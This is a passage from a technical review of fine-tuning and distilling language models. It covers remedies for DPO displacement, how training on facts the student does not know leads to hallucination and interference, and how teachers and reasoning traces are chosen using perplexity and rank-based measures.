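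Their remedy, SquaredPO, replaces $t \log t$ with $(\log t)^2/2$, which is lowest at $t = 1$. In the loss, this amounts to dividing $\beta$ by $t$ separately for each response, so $\beta$ doubles for a preferred response that has lost half its probability. When trained on TL;DR, Llama-3-8B-Instruct showed less displacement with SquaredPO than with DPO and performed about as well.

This account is compatible with the one based on similarity. The proof shows that the DPO loss has solutions in which the preferred response has become less likely, and the gradients determine whether training moves towards them. The proof treats all pairs alike, so it cannot explain why displacement is greater for high-scoring pairs.

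### What happens in general chat

Later work mostly accepts similarity as a cause of displacement. *A Zeroth-Order Paradigm for LLM Preference Alignment* (2026) uses it to explain why DPO handles ambiguous pairs badly, and evaluates parameter changes by whether they make the preferred response more likely and the dispreferred one less likely. Adding an SFT term remains a common precaution. In *The Alignment Tax Is Graded* (2026), preferred responses largely kept their probability when training included such a term, but no run omitted it, so the experiments don't show that it was needed.

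*Small-Margin Preferences Still Matter* (Pang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) tested whether several of the remedies also improve a model's answers, using general instructions from UltraFeedback and Llama-3-8B as the student. GPT-4.1 judged the answers against those of GPT-4-Turbo on AlpacaEval 2. The first column of results corrects for the judge's preference for long answers.

| Training | Length-controlled win rate | Win rate |
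|---|---|---|
| SFT only | 3.73% | 10.19% |
| DPO | 9.37% | 16.77% |
| DPO on 90% of pairs, filtered by CHES score | 8.13% | 13.91% |
| DPO on 50% of pairs, filtered by CHES score | 6.16% | 11.93% |
| DPO with an SFT term | 4.25% | 8.45% |
| DPO-Positive | 4.53% | 4.04% |
| MixDPO | 14.42% | 36.65% |

Every remedy for displacement scored below plain DPO, and filtering out more pairs made the result worse. Models trained with the SFT term or DPO-Positive had lower uncorrected win rates than the model before preference training. The comparison is imperfect because the plain DPO model was a public release from another project, while Pang and colleagues trained the others.

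The results are consistent with the refusal experiment. Razin and colleagues had suggested that displacement may often be harmless in general chat, where many answers are acceptable, and had left open whether filtering would help there. If the lost probability goes to other good answers, a remedy discards training pairs or weakens the preference signal for little benefit. But the table is evidence against using these remedies by default. Scoring 60,000 pairs for CHES filtering also took about 50 minutes on eight H100 processors, compared with about 40 minutes for training.

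Pang and colleagues' method, MixDPO, runs DPO on pairs whose quality ratings differ clearly, then SFT on the preferred responses from the 7,387 pairs with the closest ratings. The SFT stage does not push down rejected responses, so it cannot cause displacement that way. But pairs with closer ratings tended to be less similar in content, as measured by a separate embedding model, so MixDPO's success is weak evidence about the CHES account. Its advantage also depended on the benchmark. On Arena-Hard, a set of difficult user requests, the same MixDPO model won 16.6% of comparisons, while plain DPO won 20.4%.

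## Fine-tuning on facts the student does not know

A teacher usually knows more than its student, so its answers contain facts the student has never learned. In a 2023 lecture at Berkeley, John Schulman, a co-founder of OpenAI, argued that training on such answers makes a model hallucinate, or present false statements as facts. Leo Gao had raised a similar problem in *behavior cloning is miscalibrated* (2021) for models that imitate people who know more than the models do.

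### Schulman's argument

According to The Decoder's report on the lecture, Schulman described a pretrained model as a store of facts and fine-tuning as learning how to use that store. If the model has already stored the genre of *Star Wars*, a fine-tuning example that asks for it trains the model to report stored facts. An example that asks for the title of the spin-off film about Han Solo trains the model to give a title even if that title never appeared in its training data. Both target answers are true, so checking the dataset for errors would not remove the problem.

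Goldberg (2023) described how training on a single example can lead to a general behaviour. A student trained on an answer it doesn't know may memorize that answer, which is harmless but doesn't help with other questions. If it instead learns something that carries over to other questions, it learns to make answers up.

The argument assumes that the target text contains facts the student lacks, that the developers can't tell which ones, and that the student generalizes from them. There is little reason to doubt the first two assumptions when a large model writes the text for a small one, but the third needs to be tested experimentally.

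Schulman and Goldberg applied the argument to small models trained on the output of OpenAI's models. Schulman predicted that these students would hallucinate more often. Goldberg added that they might decline questions they could have answered, because the teacher did not know the answer. Both recommended reinforcement learning, in which made-up answers usually get low scores. But Goldberg noted that a model that never writes "I don't know" cannot earn a reward for it, so some supervised training has to come first.

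Later experiments have measured different things, so this section distinguishes three claims. *False confidence* means that the student gives specific answers to questions it could never answer correctly. *Interference* means that learning new facts damages the student's knowledge of facts it had already learned. A *guessing habit* means that the student answers without grounds even on subjects unrelated to the new facts, including on some questions whose answers it could have recalled. Schulman's argument predicts false confidence and a guessing habit, but gives no reason to expect interference.

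### Mixing known and unknown facts

Gekhman, Yona and colleagues (2024), in *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?*, ran the founding experiment with Google's PaLM 2-S. They used short questions about people, places and organizations. To find out what the model knew before fine-tuning, they put each question to it with ten different prompts, each containing four solved examples. For every prompt they collected one "greedy" answer, built from the most likely token at each step, and 16 sampled answers. They then sorted the questions by the results:

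| Category | Greedy answers | Sampled answers | Share of questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highly known | always right | – | 24% |
| Maybe known | sometimes right | – | 23% |
| Weakly known | never right | sometimes right | 17% |
| Unknown | never right | never right | 36% |

The "unknown" label seems mostly accurate, since the fine-tuned models later answered at most 3.2% of the unknown test questions correctly. However, a model may have learned a fact that it fails to produce in 170 attempts.

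The researchers then built fine-tuning sets of equal size with different shares of unknown facts. The test questions covered other facts, which the model could have learned only during pretraining. The researchers stopped training either when accuracy on a separate set of questions peaked, which took 5 to 10 epochs, or after 50 epochs, by which point the model reproduced every training answer.

The model learned unknown facts much more slowly than known ones, even though unlikely tokens produce the largest gradients on their own logits. When accuracy peaked, the model had learned most of the known examples but only a small fraction of the unknown ones. Removing the unknown facts from the data barely changed test accuracy at that point. After 50 epochs, test accuracy was much lower with the unknown facts than without them, and the gap grew with their share of the data.

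A simple linear formula fits the results well, explaining 86% of the variation in test accuracy:

$$\text{accuracy} \approx 36.9 + 7.3\,\frac{N_{\text{known}}}{|D|} - 8.3\,\frac{N_{\text{unknown}}}{|D|}$$

Here $|D|$ is the size of the training set, and each $N$ counts only the examples the model has learned to reproduce. An unknown fact therefore doesn't lower accuracy until the model has learned it. If half the examples are unknown, learning all the unknown ones should lower accuracy by 4.15 points. In that mixture, measured accuracy fell from 43.0% at its early peak to 38.8% after 50 epochs.

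The model also lost facts it had known well. When all the training facts were unknown to it, accuracy on highly known test questions was 95.6% with early stopping and 55.8% after 50 epochs. This drop must come from interference, a guessing habit or both, because false confidence about things the model never knew cannot explain it.

Early stopping and filtering out unknown facts each prevented most of the damage. But filtering too strictly can lower accuracy. Training only on highly known facts gave a test accuracy of 40.5%, while training on maybe-known facts gave 43.6%. The maybe-known examples improved the model's accuracy on other maybe-known questions and barely reduced it on highly known ones. The most useful facts were therefore ones the model could recall only some of the time, which is evidence against choosing the most predictable text.

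A third remedy keeps the unknown questions but changes their target answers to "I don't know". In the half-unknown mixture, the model then answered 58.7% of the test questions and got 61.8% of those right. That accuracy was the same after 50 epochs. Over all test questions, the share of right answers fell from 43% to about 36%, and the share of wrong answers from 57% to about 22%.

### What the student falls back on

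Relabelling works because fine-tuned models treat unfamiliar questions much like the unfamiliar questions in their training data, as Kang, Wallace and colleagues (2024), in *Unfamiliar Finetuning Examples Control How Language Models Hallucinate*, found. A student that cannot work out the right answer to each unfamiliar question can still lower its loss by learning what such answers usually look like. The best guess that ignores the question is

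$$P_{\text{unf}} = \arg\min_{P} \sum_{i \in D_{\text{unf}}} \mathcal{L}(P, s_i)$$

where $D_{\text{unf}}$ is the set of unfamiliar training examples and $s_i$ is the target answer or reward function for example $i$. In SFT, $P_{\text{unf}}$ is simply how often each answer occurs among the unfamiliar examples. Kang and colleagues predicted that a model would move toward this distribution as test questions became less familiar.

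They tested this by fine-tuning Llama 2 7B on multiple-choice questions. In one training set, the right answers were spread evenly over the letters A to D. In another, the right answers to unfamiliar questions were split evenly between B and C. The students trained on these sets both favoured the right letter on familiar test questions. On unfamiliar ones, the first student's predictions approached an even spread over the four letters, and the second's approached half B and half C.

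In an experiment with trivia questions, a student trained with "I don't know" in place of the answers to unfamiliar questions gave that reply more often as test questions became less familiar. In a control that assigned the same number of "I don't know" labels to random questions, the student used the reply about equally often for familiar and unfamiliar questions. A student therefore has to see the reply paired with questions it can't answer. A teacher's refusals reflect gaps in the teacher's knowledge, which only partly match the student's, so copying them should work less well than relabelling the questions unfamiliar to the student.

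Kang and colleagues also tested reinforcement learning, the remedy Schulman proposed. The model scored 2 points for a right answer and −3 for a wrong one, so a random guess among four options scored 0.25 × 2 − 0.75 × 3 = −1.75 points on average. On unfamiliar questions, the model guessed when abstaining scored −3 and abstained when abstaining scored 0. Reinforcement learning thus prevents false confidence only if guessing scores lower on average than admitting ignorance.

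These experiments provide the clearest evidence for the false-confidence explanation, because changing only the unfamiliar examples changed how the students answered unfamiliar questions. They provide little evidence about interference, since the students kept answering familiar questions well.

### How new facts damage stored ones

False confidence can also arise without any fine-tuning. Zucchet, Bornschein and colleagues (2025), in *How do language models learn facts?*, trained small models from scratch on invented biographies. The default model had 44 million parameters, not counting those that represent the vocabulary. Each biography gave six attributes of a person, such as birthplace and employer. For a person it has never encountered, a model can do no better than give each possible birthplace a probability that matches how common it is. The models reached this level of performance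 early in training. As soon as they began to learn facts about individuals, they also became overconfident about people they had never encountered, though they were less confident about them than about people they had seen in training.

When the researchers then fine-tuned the models on new people, performance on the old ones collapsed within a few hundred steps, before the models had learned much about the new ones. Mixing old biographies into the data limited the final damage but did not prevent the initial drop. The models' attention patterns, which determine how much each earlier token contributes to a prediction, stayed stable, and a tiny network without attention showed the same collapse. Zucchet and colleagues concluded that the new facts corrupt associations stored in the feed-forward layers, which process each token position separately.

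The timing differs from that in the PaLM 2-S experiment, where the damage came as the model learned the unknown facts. The two experiments differ in model size, training data and measure of performance, so it is hard to say why the timing differs.

Kaplan, Gekhman and colleagues (2026), in *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It*, studied interference in larger pretrained models. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-1.5B on 8,000 highly known and 8,000 unknown facts, then tested it on held-out highly known facts. Accuracy peaked at 93% in the first epoch or two, while the student was learning the question format, then fell by about 15 points as it learned the unknown facts. When the training data contained no unknown facts, accuracy stayed high throughout. Qwen2.5-7B and Llama 3.1 8B showed the same pattern.

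To find the cause, the researchers taught the student that invented places lay in real countries. Some names combined pieces of real ones, such as "Bergadena", from Bergamo and Pasadena. Others were random identifiers such as "Loc_fcfb46ee". The student learned all the new facts in both cases. With a million name-like places, accuracy on held-out facts fell by 39 points from its peak, but with identifiers it never fell by more than 4 points. If lack of storage were the only cause, both kinds of name should have reduced accuracy by similar amounts.

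Names between these extremes did intermediate damage. The table shows the results for 10,000 facts of each kind and the average cosine similarity, before fine-tuning, between the model's representations of the invented names and of real cities.

| Invented names | Similarity to real cities | Fall in held-out accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Random identifiers | 0.45 | 2.1 points |
| Name pieces, two tokens replaced | 0.58 | 3.8 points |
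| Name pieces, one token replaced | 0.64 | 7.2 points |
| Name pieces only | 0.71 | 10.3 points |

Kaplan and colleagues explain this with a simple model of memory. Each subject $x$ has a vector $k_x$, its key, and each answer $y$ has an output vector $u_y$. A single matrix $W$ stores all the facts by adding up the products $u_y k_x^\top$, and the logit of answer $y$ for subject $x$ is $u_y^\top W k_x$. A training step on a new fact with subject $x_j$ and answer $a_j$ adds $\eta(u_{a_j} - \bar u_j)k_{x_j}^\top$ to the matrix, where $\bar u_j$ is the average output vector under the student's current predictions. For an old subject $x_h$, the logit of any answer $y$ then changes by

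$$\Delta z_y(x_h) = \eta\,\langle u_y,\, u_{a_j} - \bar u_j\rangle\,\langle k_{x_j}, k_{x_h}\rangle$$

The last factor is the overlap between the new and old keys. Its role is similar to that of $K$ in Ren and Sutherland's formula, where $K$ describes how far an update on one input carries over to another. Learning that Bergadena is in Greece also makes "Greece" more likely as the answer for Milan, because the two names have similar keys. The student forgets where Milan is once the logit of "Greece" overtakes that of "Italy". A random identifier's key overlaps less with Milan's, so learning that the identifier is in Greece raises the logit of "Greece" for Milan by less.

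The theory predicts the order of the four rows in the table but not the size of the differences. The similarity for name pieces is 1.6 times that for identifiers, but the damage is about five times as large. Kaplan and colleagues also take the results as evidence against a guessing habit, since the student saw equally many unknown facts in every condition. This conclusion is less certain, because identifiers are easy to tell from names and a student might learn to guess only when it sees one.

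Their two remedies suit different aims. Self-distillation lets the student learn new facts while limiting other changes to its predictions. After one epoch on known facts, the researchers froze a copy of the student and then continued training with the loss

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{SFT}} + \lambda\tau^2\,\mathrm{KL}\big(p^{\tau}_{\text{frozen}} \,\|\, p^{\tau}_{S}\big)$$

where the KL term is an average over the tokens of the training text, $\tau$ is the softmax temperature and $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty. The student's earlier self thus serves as a second teacher. Held-out accuracy fell by only about 2 points from its peak and ended at 91%, while the student learned almost as many new facts as with ordinary SFT. Methods that restrict the parameters instead of the predictions ended between 78% and 84%.

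The other remedy, for developers who don't want the student to learn new facts, is to train only some of the layers:

| Training | New facts learned | Held-out accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| All layers | 94.6% | 78.0% |
| Feed-forward layers only | 94.1% | 78.2% |
| Attention layers only | 1.0% | 93.1% |
| All layers, no unknown facts | – | 95.8% |

A student trained only in its attention layers still learned the question format and reached 94.6% accuracy on the known training facts. This fits Zucchet and colleagues' finding that the damage occurs in the feed-forward layers.

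### One surprising word can leak into other answers

New text can also change what a model writes about related subjects. Sun, Aksitov and colleagues (2025), in *How new data permeates LLM knowledge and how to dilute it*, inserted 1,320 short texts into the training of language models, one text per run. Each text contained one of 12 keywords naming a colour, place, job or food. One text associated joy with the colour vermilion. After training on it, the model wrote that polluted water is "often a muddy brown, but it can also be vermilion". The researchers measured this leakage, which they call priming, as

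$$S_{\text{prime}} = \mathbb{E}_{t}\left[\frac{p_{\text{after}}(\text{keyword} \mid t)}{p_{\text{before}}(\text{keyword} \mid t)}\right]$$

where $t$ ranges over prompts on the same theme, such as the colour of sand.

The keyword's probability in the new text predicted leakage best of eight measures taken before training. Keywords with a probability below about 0.001 leaked into other answers, while more likely ones hardly did. The pattern held in PaLM 2, Gemma and Llama models. It appeared in one PaLM 2 model after only three presentations of a text, 20 batches apart. The model's loss on the whole text predicted leakage less reliably, which is another reason not to judge a text by its average perplexity.

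Sun and colleagues then tested whether changing the keyword's probability would change leakage. They took the 48 texts that leaked most and added intermediate descriptions that made the keyword less surprising. Leakage fell by a median of 75% in PaLM 2 and 50% in Gemma and Llama, and the models still learned the original statement. The longer texts also differed in other ways, but ordinary rewording reduced leakage less. Discarding the largest 8% of the parameter changes instead cut leakage in PaLM 2 by a median of 96%, and the model largely retained the new statement.

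The score measures relative change, so a word whose probability rises from one in a million to one in ten thousand scores 100, even though the model will still rarely write it. The mechanism is also unclear. Sun and colleagues could not explain why leakage grew along with memorization in PaLM 2 but not in Llama or Gemma.

These results support interference more strongly than a guessing habit as the cause of the wrong answers. The wrong answers contained the word the model had just learned, and they were much rarer when prompts were about a different theme. The results also give a good reason to reword some unlikely text instead of discarding it.

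### Does guessing become a habit?

Fine-tuning on unknown facts has some effect on unrelated questions. Gekhman and colleagues tested PaLM 2-S on seven kinds of question that did not appear in the fine-tuning data. Learning where unfamiliar places were, for example, could make the model worse at saying who had founded a company. In the linear formula for these questions, the coefficient for learning unknown facts was −3.0, compared with −8.3 for the kinds of question in the training data. The researchers concluded that the model had learned to give answers it had no grounds for. But interference could also produce this result, because the model uses the same parameters to answer all the questions.

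In *Understanding New-Knowledge-Induced Factual Hallucinations in LLMs*, Dang, Hu and colleagues (2025) first trained Qwen2.5-1.5B on the birth year, death year, university and major of invented people. They then fine-tuned it on questions in which every fact about one of these attributes was new to the model. Its accuracy on that attribute fell by more than half for the people it had already learned about. Its accuracy also fell on the other attributes and on real-world questions.

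After fine-tuning, the student gave less attention to the person's name and relied more on the surrounding words, and the errors spread mainly to questions with similar wording. Adding a few known facts near the end of training restored attention to names and reduced the errors. The student seems to have learned to guess from the form of the question. This explanation is hard to reconcile with the stable attention patterns that Zucchet and colleagues observed, although their models were much smaller.

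Dang and colleagues also found that a few unknown facts did more harm when the training data contained no known facts about the same attribute. Removing the known facts gave the student less practice with that kind of question, which may explain part of the difference. Even so, a small share of unknown facts in a dataset may do considerable damage if they all concern one topic.

### From short questions to long answers

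Unlike the answer to a short factual question, a teacher's longer response mixes facts the student knows with facts it doesn't, along with explanation and advice. *Stick to What You Know* (Becker, Kemmler and colleagues, 2026) divided human-written responses to 3,468 prompts into separate claims, then tested whether Qwen3-4B-Base could answer questions about each factual claim. The model consistently recalled the answers for 79.4% of these claims, so about a fifth were unknown, compared with half in many of the short-question experiments.

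In their most controlled test, they varied the share of known claims while keeping the prompts and the numbers of answers (1,777) and refusals (302) the same. They then asked the students for biographies of 500 people.

| Known share of factual claims in training | Refusals | Supported claims | Share of claims supported |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 214 | 2,679 | 51.8% |
| 50% | 13 | 4,268 | 39.5% |
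| 0% | 4 | 3,680 | 39.1% |

Unknown claims in the training data made the biographies less accurate and almost eliminated refusals, although each student had trained on the same number of refusals. Schulman's argument predicts this result, and interference alone would not obviously cause it. But the result could also occur without a general habit of guessing, because a student whose other training responses contain unknown claims sees both confident answers and refusals on unfamiliar subjects, much as in Kang and colleagues' random-label control.

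Reducing the share of known claims from 50% to 0% made almost no difference, whereas Gekhman and colleagues found a steady decline. However, responses in the 0% group were shorter, so the comparison is not exact.

Becker and colleagues also compared ways of preparing the full dataset. After ordinary SFT, 36.0% of the claims in the student's biographies were supported. Removing unknown claims from the training responses, and replacing some responses with refusals, raised this to 56.2%. Supported claims fell from 5,061 to 2,561, and unsupported claims fell from about 9,000 to about 2,000. The student also refused to describe 252 of the 500 people, compared with four after ordinary SFT. In a separate test with unanswerable questions, the student recognized more of them but also refused more answerable questions.

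Training the student on its own answers to factual prompts did not help, with 34.0% of claims supported. Those answers have low perplexity because the student generated them, but they include its mistakes. Filtering claims by the probability the student gave them worked better, at 45.1%, though not as well as testing what the student could recall. Low perplexity is therefore a poor indicator of whether the student knows a fact.

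A reward model, which scores answers during reinforcement learning, can also give wrong scores if it is trained on a stronger model's text. Kang and colleagues trained one reward model on biographies and plot summaries by GPT-3.5 and another on texts by Llama 2 7B, the model they were fine-tuning. An automatic fact-checker supplied the training scores for both. The reward model trained on GPT-3.5's text scored unfamiliar claims much too high. When Llama 2 was trained with this reward model, 53% of the claims in its biographies were true, compared with 64% with the reward model trained on Llama 2's own text and 47% with SFT alone. For plot summaries, the figures were 54%, 80% and 45%.

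Fine-tuning on an ordinary instruction dataset appears to do less damage than the fine-tuning in the short-question experiments. Kaplan and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen2.5-1.5B on 15,000 examples from Alpaca, one of the model-written datasets that Schulman had warned about. With ordinary SFT, accuracy on held-out facts ended 7.4 points below the highest level in any of the runs, but only 2.6 points below where it had started. It ended 1.7 points below that highest level with self-distillation, and 0.9 points below when only the attention layers were trained. A judge model preferred the self-distilled student's answers slightly more often than the ordinary SFT student's, so self-distillation protected stored facts without making the student worse at following instructions.

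Nearly all of these tests cover facts about a named person, place or work. Dang and colleagues also trained students on short chains of reasoning about unknown facts. Accuracy fell on both reasoning and factual questions, most of all on the task that had contained the unknown facts. But the reasoning was simple, such as comparing two people's fields of study. The experiments do not test whether a student that copies a difficult step in a proof or a program also learns to make up steps.

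## Copying a stronger model's answers and reasoning

In 2023, many developers hoped that an open model could cheaply catch up with ChatGPT by training on its answers. Gudibande and colleagues tested this in *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs* (2023) by training student models with 1.5 to 13 billion parameters on up to 150 million tokens of ChatGPT's text. Crowd workers rated the students' answers as competitive with ChatGPT's. The researchers write in the conference version, *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary Language Models*, that the quality surprised them at first.

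The students improved much less on automatic tests. Training on a broad mix of ChatGPT's answers did not raise their scores on Natural Questions, and sometimes lowered them. The students wrote fluent, confident and well-structured answers that were less accurate than ChatGPT's. With more training data, their style moved closer to ChatGPT's, and they also took on its style on safety and toxicity. The broad mix did not give them ChatGPT's general ability, but students trained on synthetic data for Natural Questions alone did much better on that test and closed a large part of the gap.

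Factual recall is hard to improve through imitation, because a student can't work out an unknown fact from what it already knows. Imitation has a better chance of working in mathematics and programming, and later work on reasoning distillation has concentrated on them. In this work, the student trains on long worked solutions as well as the answers, and developers can discard solutions with wrong final answers.

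The gains now show up in tests with right and wrong answers. Hu, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *Hán Dān Xué Bù (Mimicry) or Qīng Chū Yú Lán (Mastery)?*, compared six student models of DeepSeek-R1, a large reasoning model, with instruction-tuned models of the same sizes and families. The student models averaged 90.0% on six reasoning tasks, compared with 85.7% for the others. Their lead was large on syllogisms (96.4% to 83.9%) but small on everyday judgements about causes (67.1% to 64.8%).

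### When a weaker teacher works better

Some students benefit more than others from a strong teacher's reasoning. For *Small Models Struggle to Learn from Strong Reasoners*, Li, Yue and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned ten student models on teachers' solutions to MATH's 7,500 training problems. When comparing two teachers, they kept only the problems both had solved, so wrong answers cannot explain the differences.

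One comparison concerned the length of the reasoning. QwQ-32B-Preview wrote long solutions in which it often reconsidered its steps, while Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, a model of the same size, wrote short ones. The other comparison concerned the size of the teacher, with Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct as the large teacher and Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct as the small one. If $P$ is a student's average score on five mathematics benchmarks after training, the two gaps are

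$$\Delta_{\text{long}} = P_{\text{long}} - P_{\text{short}} \qquad\text{and}\qquad \Delta_{\text{large}} = P_{\text{large}} - P_{\text{small}}$$

A negative gap means that the shorter reasoning or the smaller teacher gave the better student.

| Student | Long reasoning | Short reasoning | Gap | Large teacher | Small teacher | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 14.8 | 19.5 | −4.7 | 16.9 | 20.4 | −3.5 |
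| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 27.0 | 34.2 | −7.1 | 32.2 | 33.0 | −0.8 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 40.3 | 43.4 | −3.1 | 39.7 | 39.4 | +0.3 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 48.9 | 47.2 | +1.7 | 48.9 | 42.3 | +6.6 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 59.2 | 54.3 | +4.9 | 52.9 | 49.9 | +3.0 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 73.0 | 59.3 | +13.7 | 59.5 | 53.0 | +6.5 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 15.8 | 19.5 | −3.7 | 16.5 | 18.5 | −1.9 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 32.5 | 33.1 | −0.6 | 32.8 | 31.2 | +1.6 |
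| Llama-3.1-8B | 35.2 | 31.5 | +3.7 | 25.6 | 25.1 | +0.5 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 58.2 | 54.3 | +3.8 | 57.6 | 53.3 | +4.3 |

Student models with up to 3 billion parameters did better with short reasoning, and those with 7 billion or more did better with long reasoning. The smallest students also did better with small teachers than with large ones, but this reversed at a smaller student size, between 1.5 and 3 billion parameters in the Qwen family and between 1 and 3 billion in the Llama family.

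Some of these gaps are too small to mean much. Two of the five benchmarks, AIME 2024 and AMC 2023, have only 30 and 40 problems, so one more correct answer raises the overall average by 0.67 or 0.5 points. There is stronger evidence that long reasoning harmed Qwen2.5-1.5B, because the student also scored 10.7 points lower on MATH and 7.9 points lower on GSM8K, which have many more problems. With two other pairs of teachers, from the Llama and Gemma families, the sign of the gap changed less regularly with student size, but the two smallest students did worse with the larger teacher in all three pairs.

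Li and colleagues suspect that small general models know too little mathematics to follow the harder solutions. The number of parameters is probably not the real cause, because Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, a specialist in mathematics, had a much smaller gap for long reasoning than the general model of the same size and gained more from the large teacher. In the experiments with different loss functions, preparation for the subject also mattered more than size.

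Mixing the two kinds of text helped students with 3 billion parameters. With one part long reasoning to four parts short, Qwen2.5-3B averaged 45.9, compared with 43.4 for short reasoning alone. The same proportions of large-teacher and small-teacher solutions gave 45.8. Li and colleagues found this ratio to be the best for Qwen2.5-3B on the same five benchmarks, so these scores overstate the benefit of mixing. Llama-3.2-3B is a fairer test, and each mixture scored about 2 points higher on it than the better of its two components alone.

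The mixed student may have learned a compromise between the two styles, or it may switch between them. Students trained on long, short and mixed reasoning averaged 3,385, 576 and 1,249 tokens per answer. Li and colleagues show a solution in which the mixed student briefly considers an alternative and then finishes. But a student that wrote long answers to one in five problems and short answers to the rest would average about 1,140 tokens, which is close to the mixed student's average.

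Yang and colleagues trained five students on long reasoning from each of 11 teachers. The teacher's size had almost no correlation with how well the students did, and the teacher's own test scores correlated only weakly. Qwen-2.5-3B reached 34.2% with an 8-billion-parameter teacher and 29.6% with the 671-billion-parameter DeepSeek-R1, but Llama-3.1-8B did almost equally well with DeepSeek-R1 and with a 4-billion-parameter teacher.

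### How well the student's probabilities predict good text

If small models learn best from text close to their own, developers could choose the target text with the lowest perplexity. *I Learn Better If You Speak My Language* (Ren, Wu and Liu, 2024) provides some of the best evidence for this idea. Ren, Wu and Liu trained Mistral-7B and Llama-2-13B on up to 1,000 examples at a time, with solutions written by people, GPT-4 or Claude 3.5. The model-written solutions had lower perplexity than the human ones under both student models.

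Mistral solved 18.5% of algebra problems before training, 20.6% after training on the human solutions and 30.2% after training on GPT-4's. Training on the human algebra solutions also reduced its GSM8K score from 41.3% to 26.4%, whereas training on GPT-4's raised it to 55.3%. GPT-4's solutions were twice as long, but the extra detail alone doesn't seem to explain the improvement, because training on even more detailed step-by-step solutions from GPT-4 raised Mistral's algebra score to only 23.9%.

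To separate the effect of familiarity from that of content, Ren and colleagues had GPT-4 and Claude paraphrase their own answers. They then trained the students on versions with the same meaning but different perplexity.

| Student and subject | Author | Lower perplexity | Score | Higher perplexity | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral, algebra | GPT-4 | 2.10 | 30.3% | 4.66 | 23.1% |
| Mistral, GSM8K | GPT-4 | 2.20 | 60.0% | 5.58 | 54.7% |
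| Mistral, algebra | Claude | 2.24 | 27.7% | 8.98 | 21.8% |
| Llama-2, GSM8K | Claude | 2.04 | 43.3% | 3.36 | 32.6% |

The version with lower perplexity produced the better student in all 12 comparisons, although the difference was sometimes negligible. Students trained on Claude's lower-perplexity answers scored exactly the same as those trained on its original answers in all six cases, so the comparison seems to be between originals and paraphrases. A paraphrase may be clumsier or less clear as well as less familiar, so the results do not prove that familiarity was the cause.

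Training on the student's own words did not always work. On ECQA, a test of common sense, Mistral scored 68.0% after training on human explanations but 58.6% after training on its own answers that a checker had marked correct. Many of those answers had reached the right choice through bad reasoning. Having GPT-4 correct the student's answers with as few changes as possible worked better. Mistral then scored 31.4% in algebra, slightly more than after training on GPT-4's own solutions, but 56.2% on GSM8K, compared with 59.7% after training on GPT-4's solutions.

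Perplexity can also favour text in a style that the student would hardly ever produce, because each token may still be easy to predict from the ones before it. Ren, Chen and Liu (2025) point out this problem in *Efficient Response Generation Strategy Selection for Fine-Tuning Large Language Models* and propose a measure called self-aligned perplexity. It is the perplexity of the candidate text when the student is first given one of its own answers to a different question. That answer serves as an example of the student's style, so text in a different style gets a higher perplexity.

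In one case, Mistral scored 62.7% on GSM8K after training on step-by-step solutions and 59.2% after training on Claude's direct answers. Claude's answers had the lower ordinary perplexity (1.96, compared with 2.09), but the step-by-step solutions had the lower self-aligned perplexity (2.26, compared with 2.45). Over many tasks, using self-aligned perplexity to choose how to generate answers gave a modest gain, with an average score of 64.19%, compared with 62.97% for the average method and about 63.5% for always using Claude's direct answers.

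### Informative text within the student's reach

Low perplexity has a more basic drawback. The least surprising text is close to what the student would write anyway, so it has little to teach. Yang and colleagues looked for text that the student would seldom write but could easily have written. At each position, such text has a token with a low probability that still ranks near the top of the student's list. Their measure, the Rank-Surprisal Ratio, divides the sum of the ranks by the sum of the surprisals:

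$$\mathrm{RSR}(y) = \frac{\sum_k \min\big(\mathrm{rank}(y_k),\,100\big)}{\sum_k -\log p_S(y_k \mid x, y_{<k})}$$

The student's most likely token has rank 1, and a lower ratio is better. Three invented texts of four tokens each show how the ratio behaves:

| Text | Token probabilities | Ranks | Average surprisal | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar | 0.95, 0.9, 0.9, 0.8 | 1, 1, 1, 1 | 0.12 | 8.2 |
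| Within reach | 0.9, 0.2, 0.9, 0.1 | 1, 2, 1, 3 | 1.03 | 1.7 |
| Foreign | 0.9, 0.001, 0.9, 0.0001 | 1, 60, 1, 400 | 4.08 | 9.9 |

A developer who minimized average surprisal would choose the familiar text. The second text has the best ratio, because the two tokens that surprise the student still rank second and third. The foreign text surprises the student more, but its tokens rank so low that it has the worst ratio, even though the formula counts rank 400 as 100.

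Dividing the sums is the same as averaging the tokens' ratios with each one weighted by its surprisal. Without the weighting, a few highly probable tokens would dominate the average, because a token with a probability of 0.9999 has a surprisal of 0.0001 and therefore a ratio of 10,000.

To test the measure, Yang and colleagues ranked the 11 teachers for each of the five students, once by the ratio and once by the student's results after training. Spearman's correlation between the two rankings, which is 1 when they agree completely, averaged 0.86 over the students. The average was 0.49 when average surprisal replaced the ratio and 0.59 when average rank did. Among six teachers compared more closely for Qwen-2.5-7B, the best had the lowest ratio, 2.89, and wrote text of intermediate surprisal. The ratio was 3.09 for the teacher with the least surprising text and 3.83 for the one with the most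 surprising.

Raw likelihood does worse because students learn less from text that is either very surprising or very familiar, and always preferring less surprising text leads to text that is too familiar. The paraphrasing experiments seemed to favour low perplexity because they included very surprising text but none that was too familiar. The experiment with six teachers included both, and it also showed harm from very surprising text. The two versions of GPT-4's algebra solutions had average surprisals of about 0.74 and 1.54 nats for Mistral, close to the 0.65 and 1.36 nats of the best and worst of the six teachers for Qwen-2.5-7B. This comparison is rough because the students and texts differ.

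The ratio also helped choose training text. Yang and colleagues had 33 solutions to each of 5,000 problems and trained each student on one solution per problem. Qwen-2.5-7B scored 53.2% when trained on the solutions with the lowest ratio, compared with 46.4% for those with the lowest surprisal and 45.7% for a random choice. For four of the five students, training on the mixture chosen by ratio worked better than training on solutions from the best single teacher.

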